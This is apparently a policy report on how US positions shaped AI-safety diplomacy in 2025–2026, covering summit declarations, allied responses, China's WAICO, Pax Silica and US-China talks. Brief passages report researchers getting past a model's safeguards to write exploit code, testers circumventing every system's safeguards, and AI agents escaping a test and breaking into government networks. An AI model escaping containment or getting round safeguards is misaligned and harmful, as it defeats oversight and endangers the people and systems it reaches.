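India kept much of the substance but changed the wording. The signatories still support energy-efficient AI and acknowledge AI's growing demands on natural resources, and they want to broaden access to the technology. India seems to have wanted to keep these subjects while avoiding words that an important guest disliked. If it had lost interest in the environment or in poorer users, it would have cut these passages.

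Few other governments had an obvious reason to want those words removed. India, China and the EU had signed a statement in Paris with "Inclusive" and "Sustainable" in its title. Russia signed in New Delhi but not in Paris, so it might have had its own objections. However, only the American objections appear in press reports.

The United States then signed again. MeriTalk noted that the declaration's emphasis on voluntary measures and innovation matched positions the Trump administration had taken. We would expect that emphasis if India had written or revised the text to get the United States to sign. Vaishnaw openly wanted as many signatories as possible, and the United States was the most valuable one he could add.

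India could have done this without any American request. After Paris, it knew roughly what the administration would refuse to sign, and its drafters could have left that out from the start, which would still be a form of American influence.

### Evidence for other causes

The case for American pressure is much weaker for the passages on severe risk, which matter most for frontier AI. France had moved the series away from safety before Trump returned. In May 2024, eight months before his inauguration, the leaders in Seoul said they looked forward to an "AI Action Summit", and Biden's government agreed to that text. The leaked Paris draft, which omitted existential risk, dates from ten days after the inauguration. Early American pressure is therefore possible, but the French organisers had their own reasons to leave the subject out.

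India had its own priorities too. Ravindran said existential risk would have been the wrong opening topic for a summit in the Global South, where AI might improve basic healthcare and education. He did not object to discussing safety, but wanted to discuss it alongside deployment. Singh and colleagues say India did not push to include "safety" in the declaration, even though its working group had proposed the AI Safety Commons.

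Ravindran's account also offers a more ordinary explanation for weak wording. His group produced a guidance note on national AI policy that 22 countries endorsed, but he said almost none would have supported it if it had told governments what to do. The Trusted AI Commons did not receive enough money to develop its own tests, so at first it will only collect other people's work. Both problems could have arisen without US involvement.

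He argued less convincingly that the summit had not neglected safety. He estimated that more than 60% of its events dealt with safety and related matters, but he included access and cross-border collaboration in that figure. The events also do not show what governments were willing to sign.

The signatories in New Delhi had enough material for a stronger text. Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report 2026 there, which, according to Brookings, covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance what it will do if a model reaches a given capability level. Ministers in Seoul had promised to work on both thresholds and future reports of this kind, but the New Delhi signatories mentioned neither.

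Judged by timing, the sceptics were therefore mostly right about severe risk, because the summits had drifted away from it before the Trump administration could have had much effect. The defenders have a better case on the UN and on the word "safety". The losses most plausibly due to the administration were diplomatic support for UN work and some social and environmental language, and these did little direct harm to the testing of frontier models.

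### What the United States accepted elsewhere

The G7 summit in Évian in June 2026 suggests that the administration is selective about which joint texts on AI safety it refuses. The leaders adopted nine declarations, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). One called for a safer digital space for children and included commitments to build in safety from the design stage, adapt AI systems to the user's age and act together against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

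The Évian commitments also favoured a harmonised framework among advanced economies over isolated national rules. Unless the United States attached a reservation, it accepted language on children that goes well beyond anything in the New Delhi Declaration. That is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's claim four months earlier that AI governance must be local. The administration may have made an exception because child protection is popular in the United States and was on Kratsios's list of subjects for national legislation.

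On frontier AI, Évian looks more like New Delhi. The leaders' texts left out the Hiroshima process, although the G7 had updated the process's reporting framework only the month before. Tanner and colleagues do not say who wanted it left out, and France, not the United States, hosted the summit. The leaders did not abandon the subject altogether, since they discussed sharing information about AI incidents.

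The American record at the UN is similarly mixed. The administration opposed UN work on AI and had attacked the Global Dialogue, but Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke at the forum in Geneva in July 2026, mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

Three other cases that differ in subject and setting would be useful tests: the G20's declarations since 2025, the declaration on military AI from the A Coruña summit in February 2026, and the list of governments that backed the International AI Safety Report 2026. The safety report is the most revealing because it reviews evidence and commits nobody to a policy. If the administration refused to back it, a dislike of regulation or of social language would not easily explain why. Backing it would suggest that the administration still accepted joint scientific work on severe risks and objected mainly to the politics of the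 summits.

### Drafting records that would settle the question

The final texts can show when wording disappeared, but not who removed it. Four kinds of record could:

- India's first draft of the New Delhi Declaration, and every version before 10 February 2026. If "safe" and "inclusive" were in the first draft and vanished after American comments, the case for pressure would be close to proven. If India never included them, it either had other priorities or anticipated the objections.
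- Governments' written comments on those drafts. They would show whether China, Russia or anyone else wanted the same changes as Washington.
- The Paris drafts from before 20 January 2025, above all the one that EU governments discussed on 14 January. A passage on severe risk in that draft would weaken the claim that France had already dropped the subject.
- Any proposals on risk thresholds that governments prepared after Seoul. If none existed, there was nothing for the new American administration to block.

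Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If its organisers publish their first draft of the declaration, outsiders will be able to see how it changes.

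## Did partner governments follow, hedge or go on without it?

None of America's main partners fully copied its turn. Britain came closest in early 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute and put off a law on frontier AI. But the institute kept testing models, and by late 2026 the British prime minister was calling for a global agreement. The European Union delayed one part of its AI law and started to enforce another. India, Japan, South Korea and Canada stayed on good terms with Washington but continued the joint work it disliked. None of these partners joined the AI organisation that China founded.

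In the table, a government "followed" Washington if it gave up work that the administration opposed. It "hedged" if it moved towards the American position in some ways while keeping or building alternatives. It "went on" if it mostly carried on regardless.

| Government | Closer to the American position | Further from it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Refused to sign in Paris, postponed its AI bill | Kept testing frontier models, proposed a G20 agreement on AI safety | Hedged |
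| European Union | Delayed duties on high-risk systems | Gained powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, ratified the Council of Europe convention | Went on |
| India | Joined Pax Silica, hosted a declaration that Washington could sign | Signed in Paris | Hedged |
| Japan | Passed an AI law without penalties | Signed in Paris, signed the Council of Europe convention | Hedged |
| South Korea | Delayed fines under its AI law | Signed in Paris, brought a binding AI law into force | Went on |
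| Canada | Has no general AI law | Signed in Paris, signed the Council of Europe convention | Went on |

### Britain's institute changes its name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* noted that this came three days after the Paris summit. In a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

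Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name almost four months before the Trump administration renamed its own institute. British ministers were therefore not copying the administration, though they may have guessed what it would like. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the change as a hint that Britain, like the United States, would rely on lightly regulated innovation for growth.

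The work changed less than the name. The institute gave up its interest in bias and free speech, according to Computing, and gained a team on criminal misuse, which it runs with the Home Office (the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Kyle told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", in a statement that Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces. For frontier AI, that was largely true. In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives some of its results:

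- Models completed about 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023.
- AI systems helped people without expertise succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.
- The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.
- Testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried.

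The institute also kept loss of human control on its agenda, although its American counterpart's mandate did not include it. In November 2026 UK AISI warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but stressed that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). The new name may have been a concession, but it did little to reduce the institute's work on frontier risks.

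### Britain's missing AI bill

The evidence that Washington influenced British legislation is stronger. Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted in Hansen's *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The planned bill would have required companies to submit large language models to the institute for testing, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. This would have made a voluntary arrangement compulsory.

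Ministers originally meant to publish the UK's AI bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025, three Labour sources told the Guardian that it would not appear before the summer because the government wanted to align with the Trump administration (Courea 2025, *No hard proposals' UK bill was delayed by Trump re-election*). Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported fears of an American backlash, and City AM reported fears of discouraging investment, particularly by American technology companies. The Labour sources were anonymous, but they had been briefed on the plans, and their account fits the timing.

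None of them described an American demand. British ministers seem to have delayed the bill because of what Washington might do. That is still American influence, though ministers could have resisted it more easily than a threat.

Pressure from Washington explains the first delay better than the later ones. By mid-2025, after complaints from artists, UK ministers wanted a wider bill that also dealt with copyright, and they did not expect it until after May 2026 (Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*). Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, had not produced a bill by September (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators.

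Burnham has since given a different reason for waiting. He told MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come before further national law, and his government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This reverses the order Kratsios recommends, in which each country makes its own laws. It also means that American opposition could delay the British bill by delaying the international principles.

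Ministers have promised changes to a cybersecurity bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. When they announced this in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Britain has ended up close to the American position on binding rules, even though its prime minister now talks about AI risk very differently from Trump.

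### The European Union's delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law. It sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. But the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including the power to fine developers, began in August 2026.

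American officials had pressed Europe for lighter rules. Vance criticised its "excessive regulation" in Paris, and Trump had called EU fines on technology companies "a form of taxation" the month before, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Europeans also had their own reasons to delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and large European companies had lobbied for a pause.

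The EU's choice of what to postpone suggests that the European reasons for delay mattered more than American pressure. It postponed the high-risk duties, which also affect many European employers, banks and software firms. Relaxing the rules on general-purpose models would have been the obvious way to please Washington, because those rules fall mainly on American developers. American complaints may still have helped the Europeans who wanted a delay.

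The Commission's use of its new powers will be a harder test. Officials who feared tariffs could go easy on an American company without changing the law, and outsiders might never find out. Four months of enforcement is too short to tell how the Commission will use those powers.

### India, Japan, South Korea and Canada

Canada and Japan signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 11 February 2025, the same day the United States declined to sign the AI summit statement in Paris. The convention is a treaty, a much more serious kind of text than the statement, but neither country had ratified it by late October 2026.

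At home, Japan prefers light rules. Its AI law of May 2025 mainly promotes the technology and has no penalties. The United States probably had little influence on this approach, since Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, when the group wrote its voluntary Hiroshima code.

Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in early January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. Trump had not yet taken office, so the lapse is poor evidence of his influence. Canada's safety institute has also stayed active in the international network.

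South Korea is the clearest example of a close American ally that legislated anyway. In December 2024 its parliament passed a general AI law that includes safety duties for developers of very large models, and the law took effect in January 2026. The government promised companies a grace period before imposing fines, which softens the law for now. South Korea also hosted the network's meeting in July 2026.

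India had the most to gain from working with everyone. It signed the Paris statement, then hosted a summit whose declaration Washington could accept, and joined Pax Silica during the summit. In November 2025 it issued national AI guidelines that rely mostly on existing law. The Trump administration could approve of much of this, but India would probably have adopted similar policies anyway, because it wanted cheap access to AI and more investment.

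### What happens when Washington switches off a model

Most of these governments depend on AI models that American companies run and on chips that American companies design. A country that loses access to new chips can keep using the ones it has already bought, at least for some years. But access to a closed model can end within hours, because the model runs on the developer's servers.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. On 12 June, the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce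 Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government was worried about a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company was describing its own product, although it says that CAISI tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. Anthropic then trained a new filter that, by its figures, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

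The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still discussing with the government when its other Mythos partners, including those abroad, could have access.

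The suspension lasted less than three weeks and affected Americans too, so it probably did little lasting harm to foreign users. But the order covered citizens of both allied and adversary countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it an escalation in the use of export controls and told developers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. An expert told Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that it would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific.

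Three months later, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration said it wanted to make sure models were secure before partners received them. Kelly (2026) described this in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

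On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Accounts differ on how much access it had lost before then. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that Washington had blocked all testing bodies outside the United States. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, though UK AISI had said nobody outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Narayan did not list every model under test, so his announcement does not show whether Mythos 5.1 was included.

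The Indian Express quotes him as saying of Britain's position that a country that depends on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI has expert staff and a large budget, but developers give it models under voluntary agreements, and the US government can evidently persuade them to stop.

This kind of dependence encourages governments to hedge. A government could lose access to models its researchers and businesses need whether it openly opposes Washington or relies on it wholly, so it makes sense to stay on good terms while looking for other suppliers and partners. The two episodes made this danger much less hypothetical, though there is no good evidence that the June suspension alone caused any government to change its policy.

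### Proposals for cooperation among middle powers

Middle powers are countries with real diplomatic or technical influence that cannot match the United States or China. The Center on International Cooperation saw AI diplomacy moving at three levels in September 2026: coalitions of like-minded states, talks between the United States and China, and UN processes.

Britain has made the most ambitious proposal. It takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit on 27 and 28 November that year. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

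- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three would bring back subjects that the summit declarations had dropped since Seoul. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of UK AISI, which is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. This could help governments without their own testers, whatever the G20 decides.

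The plan's weakness is that the G20 includes both the United States and China and normally works by consensus. Burnham had proposed a "single set of global principles and standards" in New York in September, and Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. Britain could weaken the compact until Washington accepts it, or agree it with fewer countries. A smaller agreement might contain stronger promises, but it would leave out the government best placed to make American developers keep them.

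Others want middle powers to gain more bargaining power first. Tom Ough suggested in *UnHerd* that Britain adapt open-weight models and greatly expand its data centres, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. This would deal directly with the problem of June 2026, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer's government decides. But it would be expensive, and Britain would still need to buy the chips. Narayan has made a narrower proposal to use Britain's experience in semiconductor design to develop ways of verifying that AI systems follow agreed rules.

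The campaign group ControlAI drafted a more radical plan, a bill to ban artificial superintelligence in Britain. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines the technology by its ability to neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible for the country's security. The bill would also restrict the "precursors" of such systems and commit Britain to seeking an international ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026 without government support, so it has little chance of becoming law.

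Most of this is still at the proposal stage. The most developed cooperation without American leadership is in the network of safety institutes, which Britain now coordinates and which still includes the United States.

### China's new organisation

In Shanghai on 26 July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The same day, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which favours the UN as the main channel for AI governance and calls for help for developing countries and joint work on safety. Three days earlier, the White House had released its own AI Action Plan, which presented a very different view of international institutions.

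The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, five of them on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). A Council makes its decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and any state may join, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists three priorities:

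1. building AI capacity, through training, joint research and the exchange of policies;
2. matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, including through open-source projects;
3. supporting the UN, the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals.

WAICO is founded on a treaty, which makes it more formal than any of the AI summits, but its priorities do not include testing frontier models, inspecting developers or setting limits on dangerous capabilities. The agreement lists reducing risks and promoting safe AI only as general aims. WAICO is mostly a development organisation, and SESEC compares it with China's Belt and Road programme of infrastructure abroad.

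Defenders of the earlier commitments warned that American withdrawal would hand leadership to China. WAICO's membership gives that claim only partial support:

| Group of countries | Members of WAICO | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 countries at Bletchley | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya | The other 24, including India, Saudi Arabia and Singapore |
| The 10 initial members of the safety institutes' network | Kenya | The EU and the other eight countries |
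| The 19 countries in the G20 | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, the United States and others |

No EU country has joined. Kenya is a member but also belongs to the American-founded network, and evidently saw no need to choose. India is probably the most important absentee. It shares China's interest in access to AI for poorer countries and belongs to the BRICS group with China, Russia and Brazil, but it is also China's rival.

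SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the organisation's 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and population, though more than a third of those people live in China. Guterres attended the signing ceremony. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference that opened the next day (Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026)). Many governments were therefore willing to attend the conference without joining the organisation.

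The American turn also probably did not cause China to create WAICO. SESEC traces the idea to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in 2023, while the Biden administration was helping to build the summit series. The turn did make the organisation easier to promote. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes two paths, WAICO and an American approach based on export controls. A government that had seen Washington cut off foreign users a month earlier might find that contrast persuasive, especially if it could not afford American models anyway.

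China has gained a forum in which it is the leading power and most members have limited technology of their own, but it has not won over the countries that worked with the United States on AI safety. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. The best evidence will be what the Council recommends and whether countries with other options, such as Brazil and Kenya, write those recommendations into law.

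## Can American-led pacts and talks with China replace multilateral commitments?

American-led pacts and talks with China have so far replaced very little of the multilateral commitments. The Trump administration built Pax Silica, a group of partner countries, to secure the supply chains behind AI. It was never designed to replace those commitments, and its declarations contain almost nothing on how AI models behave. The administration has also opened talks with China on the dangers of advanced models, which do address model behavior. The talks could produce a direct line for the two leading AI powers to warn each other about accidents, which no earlier agreement provided. But by early December 2026 there was no public sign that the line was open, and neither government had published any limits on AI agreed with the other.

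### Pax Silica before November 2026

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, signed the group's founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA (2026), a broadcaster funded by the US government. The department said that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure a country, and that it did not mean to isolate anyone. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg said more bluntly that opponents were using dependency "as a leash" and that American-led systems had to become "the global default".

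In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members recognise that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security and prosperity. The American-led UN resolution of 2024 also called for trustworthy AI, but in a pact about suppliers the word more likely means systems from trusted countries. The declaration seems to exist in more than one version. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a sentence recalling Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. A copy on a Lithuanian government website lacks that sentence, so Washington may have been willing to drop it for some governments.

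At the group's second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" and urged them to pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, instead of trying to build every part of the supply chain at home. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, told the summit it was time to "dispel the myth" of global AI governance at the UN or in China's new AI organisation (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Both men presented the declaration as an alternative to international rules, and neither described it as a way to make models safer.

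Thirty-five countries signed it, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), although Landau spoke of support from "more than 20". Pax Silica itself has fewer participants. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean defends the pact but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

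The funding is uncertain too. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited applications to build a "Silicon Highway", on which it planned to spend up to $50 million. The system would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to identify suspicious cargo, beginning in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent, and by 17 November it had found no confirmed recipient of the cargo award. If someone does build the system, Pax Silica will have a means of verification, which Bletchley and Seoul never had, but it will cover only shipments and not AI models.

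### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which covers four subjects:

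- Supply chains: the signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" by using more varied and trusted suppliers, and they stress coordinated efforts against economic coercion and market-distorting policies.
- Theft: they agree on a definition of sensitive technologies. It covers goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage if they stole or otherwise acquired them.
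- Infrastructure: they define what they want to protect, including ports, transport, communications, energy and the digital platforms that coordinate them.
- Further work: they resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on policies that favour innovation, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and "SI security and resilience".

VOA reported that the signatories would work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology, but the text is weaker. It calls protection "a shared endeavor" and reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", which leaves each government to set its own.

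No clause of the declaration concerns the safety of models. The signatories did not agree to test models, set thresholds for severe risk, report accidents or ask anything of developers. They came closest when they said that the "misuse" of sensitive technologies could endanger their security. Those technologies include software, which probably covers a model's weights, and preventing the theft of weights is a safety measure. But the signatories did not tell any company to guard its weights better.

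The working group on security and resilience could go further if its members wanted it to. Six of the ten signatories are founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, so they already have staff who know how to test models, but the declaration contains no request for those staff to take part.

The agreement has the same legal form as the declarations of 2023 and 2024. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* describes it as a non-binding political understanding that assigns no funds and starts no new factories. Pax Silica may still become more than the kind of symbolic effort Kratsios criticised, because its members depend on one another for chips, machines and materials, but the text does not guarantee that.

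The pact is also far from meeting its own goals. China is the main refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard.

### The European signatures

The European Union joined Pax Silica in June but did not sign in San Francisco. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had objected to vague definitions, to the word "superintelligence" and to risks to their freedom to regulate. A footnote in the final text partly addressed the objection to "superintelligence" by explaining that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence.

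Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited by A News. By early December there was no clear evidence that any of them had, though they may have signed with little press coverage.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, seemed to doubt that depending on Washington was safe. On 3 December she told a conference in Paris that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was riskiest (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)). Europeans had been among the foreign users who lost access to Anthropic's models in June.

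### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September 2026, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That was sensible, since a dispute over chips could have blocked any agreement on incident alerts.

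Five days later, at the end of Trump and Xi Jinping's Washington summit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The dialogue's next meeting is due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel the next day and said they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

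A working channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into Chinese government networks, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American state and retaliate. American officials could use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident and how to stop the agents. The company would have to tell them about the accident promptly, and Chinese officials would have to believe their explanation. Chinese officials might doubt it, because a government that had launched a real cyberattack could also claim that a model had escaped.

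Bessent described wider plans on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be much closer to the work of the safety institutes than anything in Pax Silica. It would also be new, because China has never belonged to the institutes' network. There is no public sign that the exchange took place.

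Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Reuters reported that the channel was not yet operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials (VOA). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government is known to have announced the channel's opening since then.

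### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit at which Trump also spoke against "globalist" regulation. Trump said afterwards that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day in Washington he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that no details had followed.

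The Chinese account was more cautious. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes the official news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. Xi was urging this, whereas Trump described a decision the two men had already made. After Trump's press conference, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported him as saying that the countries "could work together" on safeguards. Xinhua and Global Times also kept writing "artificial intelligence", although the White House had said in September that both sides would call it super intelligence.

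The two accounts are compatible. The leaders may have had a friendly conversation in which both said they worried about AI, and Trump then presented it as more of a deal than it was. Or they may have reached a real agreement whose details officials had yet to work out. Global Times quoted a Chinese economist, Cui Fan, who thought the United States wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That fairly describes the American position and is close to what Amodei had proposed.

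China may find the advantage harder to accept. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the meeting. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted there, thought Xi aimed to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

### Human involvement in military decisions

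On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a limit to military AI, but he described the limit in different ways during the interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A rule about any decision would cover an air-defence system that picks its own targets, while a rule about starting major operations might not.

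The evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's account. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with it but did not mention the armed forces.

Biden and Xi had already affirmed at their November 2024 meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its published account of the meeting.

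| | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Trump and Xi, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Major military operations, or any military decision, depending on the wording |
| Role of humans | Control over the decision | Involvement in the decision |
| Where it appears | The White House's written account | Bessent's interview |
| Verification | None | None announced |

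The 2026 version is more ambitious, since most military uses of AI have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It is also much harder to apply, because it covers "major" operations, a term that needs defining. A promise about using nuclear weapons hardly needs definitions, since using one is a single, unmistakable act that few people can order.

"Involvement" could also mean as little as giving an officer ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, which may not amount to control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, which would increase that pressure on both sides.

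The understanding is at least consistent with the administration's earlier preference for discussing military AI outside the UN.

### Both tracks compared with the earlier commitments

The earlier commitments had five main functions but performed some of them badly, so a fair comparison considers what they achieved as well as what they promised.

| Function | Earlier commitments | Pax Silica | Talks with China |
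|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | The International AI Safety Report, and research plans in the institutes' network | Common definitions of sensitive technology, but nothing on how models behave | A planned exchange of good practice |
| Common testing | One joint pilot test by late 2024, and shared guidance in 2026 | None | A planned exchange on testing before release, but no joint tests |
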